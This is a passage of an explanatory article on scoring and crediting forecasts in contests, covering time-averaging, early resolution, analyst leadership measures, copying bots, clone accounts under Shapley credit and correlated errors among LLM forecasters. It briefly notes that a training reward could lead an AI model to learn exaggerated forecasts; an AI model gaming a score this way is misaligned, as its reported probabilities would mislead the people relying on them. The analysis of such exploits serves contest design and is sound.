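Leave-one-out and Shapley credit don't account for when each forecast was made. Many contests keep a question open for weeks, and a forecast of 70% is more useful a month before the outcome than an hour before it, because people have longer to act on it and it usually adds more to what they already know.

Suppose the drug question is open for 30 days and the market price starts at 50%. Forecaster 1 has seen the trial report and says 70% on the first day. After 20 days the company publishes the report and the price rises to 70%. This time forecaster 2 reads the report only after it is published, and also says 70%. The regulator approves the drug at the end of the month. Both forecasters gave the same probability, but only forecaster 1 gave it before the price reached 70%.

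Stock analysts, who forecast companies' profits, get a commercial reward for being early. *Analysts' Dynamic Decisions* reports that their first forecasts generate 1.7 times as much trading as later ones, and brokers earn commission on trades. One explanation is that investors know less early on, so an early forecast removes more of their uncertainty than an equally precise later one.

### Averaging over the life of a question

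The most common way to reward early forecasts is a time-averaged score, which weights each forecast by how long it stood. Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. The example uses Baseline scores, so a forecast of 50% earns zero.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | none | 40% | 70% | 70% (held over) | 80% | |
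| Baseline score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

The forecaster did nothing on day 4, so the 70% from day 3 still counted. Day 1 scored zero, as if the forecaster had said 50%. Someone who said 80% on day 1 and kept that forecast would have averaged +68, while someone who waited until day 5 to say 80% would have averaged +14.

Filling the empty days with zeros works only because this score compares the forecast with a baseline. Zero is a perfect raw log score or Brier score, so averaging raw scores this way would give the best result to people who never made a forecast. With raw scores, the empty days should get the baseline's score instead.

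**Coverage** is the fraction of a question's lifetime during which a forecaster had an active forecast, which is 80% in the example. Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prizes in proportion to e^score × coverage, where the score was the sum of a forecaster's Relative scores. Coverage doesn't depend on how good the forecasts are, so someone who matched the crowd's median from start to finish would have a score of zero and full coverage, giving e⁰ × 1 = 1. A forecaster who joined every question halfway through and beat the median by a total of 0.5 would get only e^0.5 × 0.5 = 0.82.

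The current system adds up time-averaged Peer scores and makes each prize proportional to the square of the total. A forecaster who joins every question halfway through gets half the points and a quarter of the prize money of an equally good forecaster who was there from the start. But squaring also rewards erratic results, because a total that varies widely has a larger average square than a steady one with the same average. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

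A **spot score** counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment. On Metaculus, that is normally when the site reveals the crowd forecast, which it hides at first to discourage copying.

An organiser can also set explicit **lead-time weights**, which fix in advance how much each day counts. Metaculus has done this with coverage, letting the hidden period count for 50% or 100% of the total. On a 30-day question with three hidden days and a 50% weight, each hidden day counts nine times as much as a later day.

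The time average and the spot score are special cases of such weights. The table applies four sets of weights to the five-day record.

| Rule | Weights on days 1 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Time average | one fifth each | +27 |
| Spot score on day 2 | all on day 2 | −32 |
| Spot score on day 5 | all on day 5 | +68 |
| Weights that fall over time | 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15, 1/15 | +12 |

Honest reporting is the best strategy under all four, because each day's score is proper and a sum of proper scores with fixed weights is also proper.

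None of these rules fixes a weak baseline. A forecaster measured against 50% scores best at the end, when everyone else may also know the answer. In the 30-day drug example, forecaster 1 averages 33.6 points over a flat 50% (on that example's natural-log scale) and forecaster 2 averages 11.2, although forecaster 2 only repeated published news. Measured against the market price at each moment, forecaster 1 averages 22.4 points and forecaster 2 gets zero. Forecaster 1 gets 22.4 because it was 33.6 points better than the market for two thirds of the month.

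Under this measure, forecasters would do better to keep a good forecast secret than to persuade anyone with it. If traders saw forecaster 1's 70% and moved the price to match within an hour, the credit would fall from 22.4 points to about 0.05. A market scoring rule avoids this by giving 33.6 points for the move from 50% to 70%, however quickly others agree. An organiser who wants to use the moving price can keep forecasts sealed until the question closes, but the public can't use them before then.

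### When a question resolves early

Some questions can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the end, such as Metaculus' example of whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. If the score averaged only the days before the question resolved, forecasters could exploit it by forecasting nearly 100% at first and lowering the figure later. The early forecasts would make up much of the average if the landing happened soon, but only a small part if it didn't.

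A smaller example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a question asks whether the regulator will approve a drug within ten days. The regulator will consider the drug only once, at the end of day 1, and the chance of approval is 30%. If the regulator approves it, the question resolves yes immediately. Otherwise it stays open until day 10, and everyone can safely lower their forecasts to 0.1%, the lowest Metaculus allows.

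If only the days before resolution count, the day 1 forecast makes up the whole score after an approval but a tenth of it after a refusal. The best report on day 1 is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) = 81%. The table shows the expected Baseline scores.

| What counts | Honest forecast (30%) | Exaggerated forecast (81%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the days before the question resolves | 44.2 | 74.0 |
| All ten days, with zero for days after it resolves | 64.1 | 55.2 |

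Metaculus uses the second rule. It treats each moment that a question is open as a separate question, and the weights on these moments must be equal or at least set in advance. Under the first rule, the weights depend partly on the outcome, so forecasters can gain by shifting their forecasts toward the outcome that would give today's forecast more weight.

The drawback is that some people get low scores for being right. If a question is due to run for a year but resolves after a month, a forecaster who predicted 80% throughout that month gets +5.7 instead of +68. Everyone else's score shrinks in the same proportion, so comparisons on that question are still fair.

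Lead-time weights have the same problem. A rule that doubles the credit for forecasts made at least a month before the event depends on a date that nobody knows until the event happens. Organisers should measure lead time from the scheduled closing date instead. They should also avoid scoring the questions in a batch as they resolve. In a batch like the one about the Moon, all the early resolutions are yes, so a model trained on them would learn to predict yes too often.

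### Judgement or keeping up with the news

Metaculus chose time-averaging because its main purpose is to give the public accurate forecasts in real time, and time-averaging encourages people to update their forecasts. A spot score counts only the forecast at one chosen moment, so a forecaster has no reason to correct a mistake after that. Metaculus thinks one-off scores suit events in which everyone forecasts at the same time.

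But Metaculus also worries that time-averaging makes good judgement harder to measure. Forecasters have to keep updating as news arrives, or simply as time passes, and those who forget may score badly even if their judgement was excellent.

The passage of time alone can have a large effect on scores. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and the risk is the same every day. If it hasn't happened after six months, the chance that it will happen in the rest of the year is 29%. With one month left, the chance is 6%. If the year ends without the event, someone who lowered the forecast every day averages +50 on the Baseline score, while someone who left it at 50% gets zero. Both had the same information about the event. A contest could make this adjustment automatically by letting forecasters submit a daily risk instead of a single probability.

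Metaculus listed several alternatives that would not require constant updating.

The first is to score only the last forecast made before the hidden period ends, which the spot score in Metaculus' current guide makes possible. The hidden period usually lasts two or three days, though it can last weeks in tournaments. People would have to rely on their own research, and they couldn't gain by looking for old questions that nobody had updated. Scott Alexander's annual forecasting contest works in a similar way, scoring everyone on the forecasts they held shortly after it opened.

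The second is to use the Peer score at 10% of a question's life, about day 36 of a year-long question. This gives forecasters more time for research and still tests them long before the outcome. But the crowd forecast may be visible by then, so copying is easier than under the first rule.

A third idea is to weight each question by the share of its duration that a forecaster covers. Suppose someone has an average Peer score of +20 over 40 questions, then joins another question halfway through and keeps a score of +20 from then on. Their time-averaged score for that question is +10, which lowers their overall average to 19.8. If the question counted as half a question, the average would stay at 20. This weighting is fairer to people who start late, but it also removes most of the reward for starting early.

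Scoring forecasts at a single moment gives everyone a reason to wait until just before that moment to submit. An organiser could choose the moment at random and announce it only afterwards, but every hour would then have the same chance of counting. The expected score would equal the time average, so forecasters would again be under pressure to keep updating. An organiser who wants both a current public forecast and a measure of judgement therefore needs two scores.

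### Stock analysts who lead and analysts who follow

Finance researchers have measured timeliness separately from accuracy for decades. *Following the leader* (Cooper, Day and Lewis, 2001) ranked analysts by how early their profit forecasts came, by how much trading the forecasts set off and by how accurate they were. The timeliness rankings were more informative than the other two, and lead analysts' forecasts moved stock prices more than followers' forecasts did.

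Their measure is the leader-follower ratio. For each forecast an analyst makes, the researcher finds the forecasts that other analysts made just before it and just after it. The formula is

leader-follower ratio = *T*₀ / *T*₁,

where *T*₀ is the total number of days between the earlier forecasts and the analyst's own, and *T*₁ is the total number of days between the analyst's own and the later ones. A leader breaks a long silence and others quickly follow, so *T*₀ is large, *T*₁ is small and the ratio is above one. A follower arrives soon after other forecasts and sets off no new ones, so the ratio is below one.

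Wang (2006), in *Leaders and Followers among Security Analysts*, a master's project, illustrates the calculation with five forecasts on each side.

| | Days since the five earlier forecasts | Days until the five later forecasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12, 10, 8, 7, 5 (total 42) | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 (total 20) | 2.1 |
| Follower | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (total 15) | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 (total 35) | 0.43 |

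(The project prints ratios of 2.6 and 0.33 because of addition errors.) A ratio of 2.1 from one forecast could easily be luck. Under the method's statistical assumptions, about one in ten analysts with no real lead would get a ratio above 2.3 from a single forecast. With ten forecasts, about one in ten would get a ratio above 1.3.

The way the ratio is calculated can make a follower look like a leader. Boulland, Ornthanalai and Womack, in *Speed and Expertise in Stock Picking*, applied the ratio to analysts' buy and sell recommendations. They left out recommendations made within 15 days of a company's earnings announcement, when everyone is reacting to the same news, and those made on the same day as another analyst's. These two filters removed about 35% of the sample. They then added up the gaps to all other recommendations within a week on either side. That total grows with the number of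 recommendations as well as the length of the gaps, so an analyst who issues a recommendation two days after five colleagues and two days before one would have a ratio of 10/2 = 5 and look like a leader. Using the same number of forecasts on each side, as Wang does, avoids this.

Followers tend to look accurate because they forecast later, when they can read the leader's forecast and any news that has come out since. In Wang's data on US technology companies, followers were slightly more accurate six months before the end of the financial year. On a scale from 0 for the least accurate analyst to 1 for the most accurate, they averaged 0.512 and leaders 0.486. One quarter ahead there was no significant difference. Leaders' forecasts were also further from the consensus. Ranking analysts by accuracy alone would slightly favour those who waited.

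Ramnath, Rock and Shane (2008), in *The financial analyst forecasting literature*, describe a study by Mozes in which the analysts who responded fastest to major news made less accurate forecasts than slower ones but improved more on the consensus at the time. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge forecasts on accuracy and timeliness together, and on accuracy relative to the consensus when the forecast was made. For a contest, this means comparing forecasts of the same age.

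It is less clear that leading is a lasting skill. Wang reports that only about 11% of leaders led again the following year, but a study in the same review found that analysts who were unusually accurate for the age of their forecasts stayed ahead in later periods. So an organiser should be cautious about giving someone extra weight in the crowd forecast just because they were early last season.

A cluster of forecasts doesn't prove that analysts followed one another, because they may have reacted to the same news at different speeds. *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?* examines cases where an analyst revises a forecast after a second analyst issues one, and measures how much the revision narrows the gap between them. Shorter intervals between the forecasts leave less time for other news to cause the revision.

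### Measuring which of two prices moves first

When two prices track the same thing, economists can ask which one reflects new information first. *One Security, Many Markets* (Hasbrouck, 1995) studies shares that trade on several exchanges at once. The prices can differ briefly but never drift far apart, so Hasbrouck treats each as a common underlying price plus temporary noise. An exchange's **information share** is the proportion of the movement in the common price that begins on that exchange.

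In his simplest example, the first market's price moves at random as news arrives, and the second copies it two periods later with some random error. All lasting price changes start in the first market, so its information share is 100%.

Real cases need an estimate of how much a surprise move in each market eventually changes the common price. If the surprises in two markets are unrelated, the first market's share is

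*S*₁ = *a*₁²*v*₁ / (*a*₁²*v*₁ + *a*₂²*v*₂),

where *a* is the lasting effect of a one-point surprise in that market and *v* is the variance of its surprises. Suppose surprises are equally large in both, but a one-point surprise in the first market moves the common price by 0.9 points and one in the second moves it by 0.3. The shares are then 0.81/0.90 = 90% and 0.09/0.90 = 10%.

If both markets often move in the same interval, the data can't show which moved first. Hasbrouck calculates an upper limit by giving a market all the credit for the shared movement and a lower limit by giving it none. Shorter intervals bring the limits closer, so he used prices for every second. For the 30 large companies in the Dow Jones index from August to October 1993, the New York Stock Exchange's median share of the credit was at least 92.7%. It handled a median of 85.3% of trading volume and only 53.5% of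 transactions.

The information share measures "who moves first", not whose price is best, and gives no credit for a move that soon reverses, even if others copy it. On 8 August 1993, with Allied Signal shares at about $74, the New York exchange posted a price over $100, apparently by mistake. The Midwest exchange matched it within three seconds, and Philadelphia followed a second later. All three returned to normal when New York corrected the price half a minute later. A measure based only on timing, like the leader-follower ratio, would count the mistake as leadership.

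Baule and Wilke (2019), in *Of leaders and followers*, used the method to compare analysts with the stock market. They converted analysts' monthly profit forecasts for S&P 100 companies into implied stock prices and compared these with actual prices over 36 years. The analysts' average information share was 4.6%, so they mostly followed the market. A second standard measure gave them 18.0%, so the figure depends heavily on the measure used. Their share was lower for companies that more analysts covered, possibly because analysts hesitate to contradict a large consensus.

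### What carries over to AI forecasts

The early-resolution rule and the need to fix weights in advance apply unchanged to AI forecasters. They matter even more when the score is a training reward, because the model could learn to give the 81% forecast in the ten-day example without anyone intending it.

Metaculus' worry about forecasters forgetting to update mostly doesn't apply to AI, since a program can update every hour. But the same model would then get a higher time-averaged score if its operator could afford to run it more often. To compare judgement, an organiser can run every system at the same few checkpoints, such as when the question opens, 10% of the way through and halfway through, and score each forecast against the market price at that moment. Continuous updating is better for providing a current forecast, though it encourages operators to race to react to headlines.

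The leader-follower ratio works poorly for AI forecasters. A bot that runs at six every morning will always be an hour ahead of one that runs at seven, even if neither is influenced by the other. Bots built on the same language model may also revise their forecasts together because they interpret the same news in the same way. The direction and size of each revision are more useful than the gap between timestamps.

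The information share is more promising for comparing an AI's forecasts with a market price, but a single question rarely has enough data. Hasbrouck had three months of second-by-second prices, while an AI that forecasts daily on a 30-day question produces only 30 forecasts. The method also assumes that a price can move without limit, whereas a probability stays between 0 and 1 and ends at 0 or 1. An organiser would have to combine many questions and allow for smaller movements near 0 and 1.

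A simpler test is to check whether the price later moves towards the forecast. Across many questions, the organiser estimates *k* in

later price − price now = *k* × (forecast − price now).

In the 30-day drug example, forecaster 1 said 70% when the price was 50%, and the price then rose to 70%, so *k* = 1. If the price is no more likely to move towards the forecasts than away from them, *k* is about zero. Estimating *k* takes days instead of months, because the questions don't have to resolve first. But if the AI's forecasts are public, traders may be copying them, as the Midwest exchange copied New York's mistake. The organiser should therefore keep the forecasts sealed during the test and check them against the outcomes once the questions resolve.

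## When forecasters copy one another

Rival forecasters, like traders, can copy a public forecast, and what they gain depends on how the organiser gives credit. Suppose we change the drug example so that only forecaster 1 has read the trial report, and says 70% on the first day of a 100-day question. A copier who knows nothing repeats the 70% a day later. Two other entrants stay at 50%, and the regulator approves the drug.

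| Scheme | Copier's points | Forecaster 1's points with no copier | Forecaster 1's points with the copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-averaged score against 50% | 33.3 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Time-averaged Peer score | 22.2 | 33.6 | 22.5 |
| Market scoring rule, copying after the forecast appears | 0 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Market scoring rule, copying before it appears | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 33.6 | 0 |
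| Shapley | 16.8 | 33.6 | 16.8 |

Under the time-averaged score, the copier gets 99% of forecaster 1's points. Forecaster 1 loses no points, but the two would split a fixed prize almost equally.

Under the Peer score, the copier also raises the average that forecaster 1 has to beat, so forecaster 1 loses a third of the points. Metaculus makes prizes proportional to the square of a forecaster's total score, so if this were the only question, the copier would take 49% of the money. A copier doesn't need to know who is well informed, because repeating the crowd's median earns a positive Peer score on average.

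The market scoring rule stops ordinary copying, since someone who repeats the posted forecast doesn't change it and so earns nothing. But anyone who sees forecaster 1's 70% before it is posted, such as a colleague or the site's staff, can post it first and take all 33.6 points.

Under leave-one-out, a single copy removes all of forecaster 1's credit. The copier earns nothing either, so copying makes sense only where hurting a rival helps the copier, as in a contest that ranks its entrants.

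Metaculus (2022) calculated that under its original tournament rules, a simple bot that copied the crowd's median forecast would have finished first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, their bots together would almost certainly have won most of the prize pool.

### Hiding the crowd's forecast

In November 2021 Metaculus began hiding the crowd's median for the first part of each question. Its guide to the change uses an example in which three forecasters and a copying bot compete for $1,000 over three questions. Each question lasts four days, and Metaculus hides the median for the first two. Prizes depend on accuracy and coverage.

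| | Prize if all four days count towards coverage | Prize if only the hidden days count |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | $108 | $149 |
| Forecaster B | $779 | $799 |
| Forecaster C | $45 | $52 |
| Copying bot | $68 | $0 |

If the median had been visible throughout, the bot would have won about twice $68. If only the days when the median is hidden count, the bot wins nothing, because it has no forecast to copy on those days.

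A smarter bot could enter 50% while the median is hidden and copy the median afterwards, which would give it full coverage. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would put this bot in the bottom half of the table, with very little prize money.

A short hidden period does less to deter copying under the Peer scores that Metaculus now uses for prizes. If the median is hidden for the first three days of a 30-day question, a bot that waits and then copies it still gets about 90% of the score it would have got by copying from the start. A spot score taken when the median is revealed solves this, because it ignores later forecasts.

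While a site hides its median, a bot can still do well by copying Polymarket's price for the same event, if there is one. The organiser therefore still needs to compare each forecast with the best public price.

An organiser who doesn't need a current public forecast can use sealed reports. Everyone submits by the same deadline and nobody sees anyone else's forecast before then, so entrants can't copy one another or post a stolen forecast first.

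In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) suggests a compromise in which a newcomer forecasts twice, once knowing only the prior and once after seeing everyone's earlier forecasts. The newcomer's reward is the first forecast's improvement on the prior plus the second forecast's improvement on the crowd. A copier with no information of its own would report the prior, then the crowd's forecast, and earn zero both times.

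The scheme gives forecaster 1 the full 33.6 points for the first forecast. But it also gives 33.6 points to everyone else who has read the trial report, and an operator who submitted the same forecast through nine accounts would receive 303.

### One rival with nine accounts

Shapley credit has a fixed total, so extra accounts can't increase what the organiser awards, but they can take credit from other forecasters. Suppose an honest forecaster and a rival have both read the trial report, and nobody else knows anything. Each gets 16.8 points. If the rival enters the same report through nine accounts, the credit is split equally among ten identical entries, so the rival gets 30.3 points and the honest forecaster gets 3.4.

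Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this weakness is general. If an entry never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller group within it, cloning the entry never reduces its owner's total Shapley credit. Overlapping information usually meets this condition, because a group that already has part of the information gains less from the rest.

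They compare the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value. Both average a player's contribution over groups, but the Shapley value gives the same total weight to every group size, while the Banzhaf value gives the same weight to every group.

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, take another approach for a market that pays people for data used in predictions. They reduce the Shapley credit of entries that resemble one another:

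credit = Shapley value × e^(−λ × total similarity to the other entries),

where the similarity between two entries runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = ln 2, each identical entry halves the credit. The penalty has to be at least that large because a cheat with one extra account collects two payments, so each payment must shrink by at least half.

The table shows what each rule pays the honest forecaster and the rival, in that order.

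| Rule | Rival has one account | Rival has two accounts | Rival has nine accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 16.8 and 16.8 | 11.2 and 22.4 | 3.4 and 30.3 |
| Banzhaf | 16.8 and 16.8 | 8.4 and 16.8 | 0.07 and 0.6 |
| Shapley with similarity penalty | 8.4 and 8.4 | 2.8 and 5.6 | 0.01 and 0.06 |
| Shapley, counting the rival's accounts as one | 16.8 and 16.8 | 16.8 and 16.8 | 16.8 and 16.8 |

The Banzhaf value and the similarity penalty both remove the gain from cloning, but they do it by leaving most of the 33.6 points unassigned. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar prove that if entrants are anonymous, no rule can both distribute the full value and resist cloning.

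Three identical entries might come from three honest people, or from one honest person and a cheat with two accounts. An organiser who can't tell the difference must pay all three entries the same. If the organiser pays out the full value, each entry gets a third, so the cheat gets two thirds, up from half with a single account.

### When honest agreement looks like copying

A similarity penalty treats honest agreement the same way as copying. In the original drug example, forecasters 1 and 2 both read the trial report, and neither copied the other. Each gets 15.4 points of Shapley credit, and forecaster 3, who knows about the factory inspection, gets 28.0. The penalty cuts the credit of forecasters 1 and 2 to 7.7 points each.

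The problem gets worse if the organiser sees only the probabilities. All three forecasters say 70%, so they look identical and each loses three quarters of their credit. Forecaster 3 drops from 28.0 points to 7.0 despite having a clue the others lacked.

Looking at more questions helps only with the right measure of similarity. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar mention cosine similarity as one option. It treats each forecaster's record as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. In the many-drug version of the example, trial reports and factory news are unrelated, yet forecasters 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.86, because probabilities are never negative and so lists of them tend to point in roughly the same direction. The penalty would cut forecaster 3's credit by 45% because of that resemblance alone.

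Subtracting 50% from every forecast before comparing them reduces their similarity to zero. An organiser should therefore compare how the forecasts differ from the public baseline, not the forecasts themselves.

Agreement can deserve credit when forecasters reach it independently. If two analysts separately read an ambiguous trial report and both conclude 70%, the organiser has more reason to trust the figure. Penalising forecasts for being similar discourages the second reading.

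Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, also object that the penalty applies to naturally correlated entries. They add that it lets spiteful rivals reduce other people's pay, as the table's last column shows. They call a rule weakly robust if cloning never raises the cloner's pay, and strictly robust if cloning leaves pay unchanged.

Their own rule is strictly robust under certain conditions. It combines the entries with a regression fitted to past data and credits each one only for its direct effect on the regression's output. If a copy is the original plus random noise, the regression gives the copy a weight of zero, so the copy gets no credit and the original's credit doesn't change.

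That proof relies on the noise, because a regression has no unique way to divide weight between two exact copies. The rule also needs a long record, since estimated weights on similar entries are unreliable when data are scarce. Falconer and colleagues used seven years of simulated hourly output from nine wind farms, while a forecasting contest may have only a few hundred resolved questions.

### Counting linked accounts as one

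An organiser who knows which accounts belong to the same operator can count them as one entrant. The honest forecaster then gets 16.8 points however many accounts the rival opens. Burnat and Davidson (2026) develop this idea for people who sell training data in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. Their method groups entries that appear to have the same origin and computes credit as if each group were one player. In simulated tests where sellers submitted duplicates and near-duplicates, ordinary Shapley credit paid cheats 1.74 times the honest amount, while the grouped version paid them 0.96 times that amount.

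Comparing entries doesn't expose every trick. In the matching-bits example, Alice and Bob each hold one bit and the organiser needs both, so Shapley credit gives each 34.7 of the 69.3 points. Alice could open a second account, report a random bit from the first, and use the second to report the same bit if her real one is 0 and the opposite bit if it is 1.

Neither report is informative alone, and the two look unrelated. But the organiser now needs three reports to get the answer and awards 23.1 points for each, so Alice receives 46.2 for her two. Burnat and Davidson use the same arithmetic to prove that no rule can both always follow Shapley's division between accounts and make extra accounts unprofitable. To catch Alice, the organiser needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as payment details, login records or identity checks.

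Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study a related trick called a shell company attack, in which the owner of a large dataset divides it among several subsidiaries. Their solution values each item of data separately and gives each owner the total for their items, so an owner's credit doesn't depend on how others divide their data. A forecasting contest could similarly credit pieces of evidence instead of accounts. The organiser would still have to recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same drug trial. Crediting evidence also wouldn't stop Alice, who turns one piece of evidence into two.

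Charging for each account is a cruder defence. In the trial-report example, Shapley credit gives the rival 5.6 extra points for a second account, 2.8 for a third and 1.7 for a fourth. A fee worth two points per question would limit the rival to three accounts, and a fee worth six would make even a second unprofitable. But a fee would also keep away honest newcomers who expect to earn little.

### Cabals and parasites

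Sempere gives a general reason why no rule for dividing credit is fully satisfactory. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four of its axioms, so any rule with a desirable property that the Shapley value lacks must violate at least one of them. Two of these missing properties concern copying.

A group should earn the same whether its members enter separately or as one team, a principle Sempere calls the irrelevance of cabals. In the original drug example, forecasters 1 and 2 together earn 30.8 Shapley points if they enter separately and 29.4 as a team, so they do better to split. Leave-one-out has the opposite problem, because they earn nothing separately but 25.1 as a team.

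Protection against parasites means that credit should reflect effort. In Sempere's example, an altruistic project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and calls Anna, who supplies all the money and time. In another version, Pamela makes the call and supplies half the money and time. If the project would have failed without the call, Shapley values give Peter and Pamela equal credit.

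Parasites, who pass on other people's work, matter less in forecasting than cabals, who collude, because an organiser is paying for information rather than effort. A forecaster who forwards an obscure document may have supplied the information the forecast lacked. Forwarding a headline that everyone has seen should earn nothing, and it will if credit is measured against a good public baseline.

Sempere proposes solving the cabal problem by fixing the list of individuals in advance and giving any group the sum of its members' credits. In a contest, identity checks can fix the list, provided that the organiser can carry them out.

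### Copying without meaning to

Identity checks and sealed reports make deliberate copying harder, but they don't help when ten honest operators build their bots on the same language model and search the same news. Their ten entries may then contain little more information than one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Even unrelated models should agree more often than that, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

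Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed with each other more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Models may therefore become less useful as second opinions as they become more accurate.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions using only each question and its background text. The models' errors, measured as the stated probability minus the outcome, had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people and calls the models "a single oracle with noise".

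That measure overstates how much the models share, because everyone's error includes the same luck in how the event turned out. In the many-drug example, forecasters 1 and 3 have unrelated clues and use them perfectly, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.81. The models' departures from the crowd's forecast would be a better measure.

In Spiro's figures, the crowd's Brier score was 0.084, and the models' scores ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. As a rough estimate, if nobody could have beaten the crowd, luck would account for about half of the variation in the models' errors, so the models' departures from the crowd would have a correlation of about 0.5.

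A correlation of 0.5 still limits what averaging can do. Averaging three independent models would remove two thirds of the squared error that isn't due to luck. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging three models removes only a third, and no number of models can remove more than half.

Newer models also make similar forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models on 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Some of this correlation is natural, since most people agree on which teams are strong.

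The average of the seven models' forecasts had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than the typical model's. That gain measures how much the models disagreed, because the squared error of an average forecast equals the individual forecasts' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the average forecast. The models typically differed from their average by only about four percentage points on each possible result.

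In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, measured how much each model adds to a team. They gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions, then tried every combination of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best team had two forecasts from Mantic's own fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

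They then found the best team without each model and measured how much the team's Baseline score fell.

| Model left out | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other, like forecasters 1 and 2 in the drug example. A contest that paid for these losses would give each almost nothing, even though neither had copied the other.

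The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers picked the best team using the same questions they measured it on and gave no confidence intervals. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* supports the general finding with a fairer test. Douven trained formulas for combining 15 models on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 newer ones. The trained formulas beat every individual model and every simple average. A simple weighted formula did about as well as a neural network, which Douven takes as a sign that the gain comes from combining varied forecasts with suitable weights.

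Reading the same sources causes the same problem as sharing a model. Suppose nine bots have read a favorable trial report and say 70%, while a tenth has found bad factory news and says 30%. Their average is 66%, although the chance given both clues is 50%. The average counts the trial report nine times because nine bots read it. Adding more bots that read the same report moves the average further from the truth.

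The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which agents with separate pieces of evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantially than agents that all saw the same evidence. The survey recommends that tests of groups of agents report how much the agents' evidence overlaps, as well as how many different models they use.

People may also copy the models, which would put the AI's forecasts into the crowd baseline and reduce the credit the AI gets for beating it. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but also towards the outcomes. After allowing for the movement towards the outcomes, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23% chance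 of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could have missed some copying.

### Signs that reveal copying

The order in which forecasts change gives one clue. The test of whether a market price later moves towards a forecast also works between two entrants, A and B. The organiser estimates *k* in

B's later forecast − B's forecast now = *k* × (A's forecast now − B's forecast now),

then swaps A and B and estimates it again. If B keeps moving towards A but A doesn't move towards B, B may be copying, or B may simply read the same news later.

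The organiser can tell slow readers from copiers by delaying the publication of A's forecasts on a random half of the questions. Before those forecasts appear, a slow reader will still drift towards them, but a copier won't.

Another sign of copying is a higher score in open rounds than in sealed ones. In the example at the start of this section, the copier earns 33.3 points when forecaster 1's forecast is visible and nothing when it isn't. But honest forecasters also do better in open rounds, because they learn from what they see, as Bridgewater's system did when its prompt included the market price. The sealed score is therefore better evidence than the gap. An entrant who does well in sealed rounds has information of their own, even if they do better in open ones, but an entrant who does well only in open rounds probably doesn't.

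Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common origin than shared correct answers, since two good forecasters will often both be right. In the tests by Kim, Garg and colleagues, one Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A match that close suggests a common origin and would justify asking both operators what their systems run on.

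An organiser who controls what entrants see can also test for copying directly, by adding a small random amount, up or down, to the crowd forecast shown to each entrant. The rules should say that the displayed figures are approximate. A pure copier's forecasts will shift by the full random amount, while the forecasts of an entrant who gives the crowd a 30% weight will shift by 30% of it on average. Over many questions, the organiser can therefore estimate how heavily each entrant relies on the crowd.

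## When news leaks or the answer is already visible

Even when forecasters don't see one another's forecasts, they can earn credit for information that took no skill to find. One system may read public news seconds before the others, or a few people may learn leaked news before its release. When researchers test a system on past events, the outcomes may already be in its training data or search results, a flaw known as outcome leakage.

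### A second's lead and a day's lead

Suppose the drug question is open for 30 days. At the end of day 20 the regulator's advisory panel publishes a vote in favour of the drug, which raises the chance of approval from 50% to 95%. The regulator approves the drug at the end of day 30.

Ten AI forecasters follow the question. In the race, all ten read the vote when it is published, and the fastest acts one second before the rest. In the leak, one of the ten hears about the vote a day early. The table shows each forecaster's points.

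| Scheme | Race: the fastest | Race: each of the others | Leak: the insider | Leak: each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market scoring rule | 64.2 | 0 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 64.2 | 0 |
| Shapley | 6.4 | 6.4 | 64.2 | 0 |
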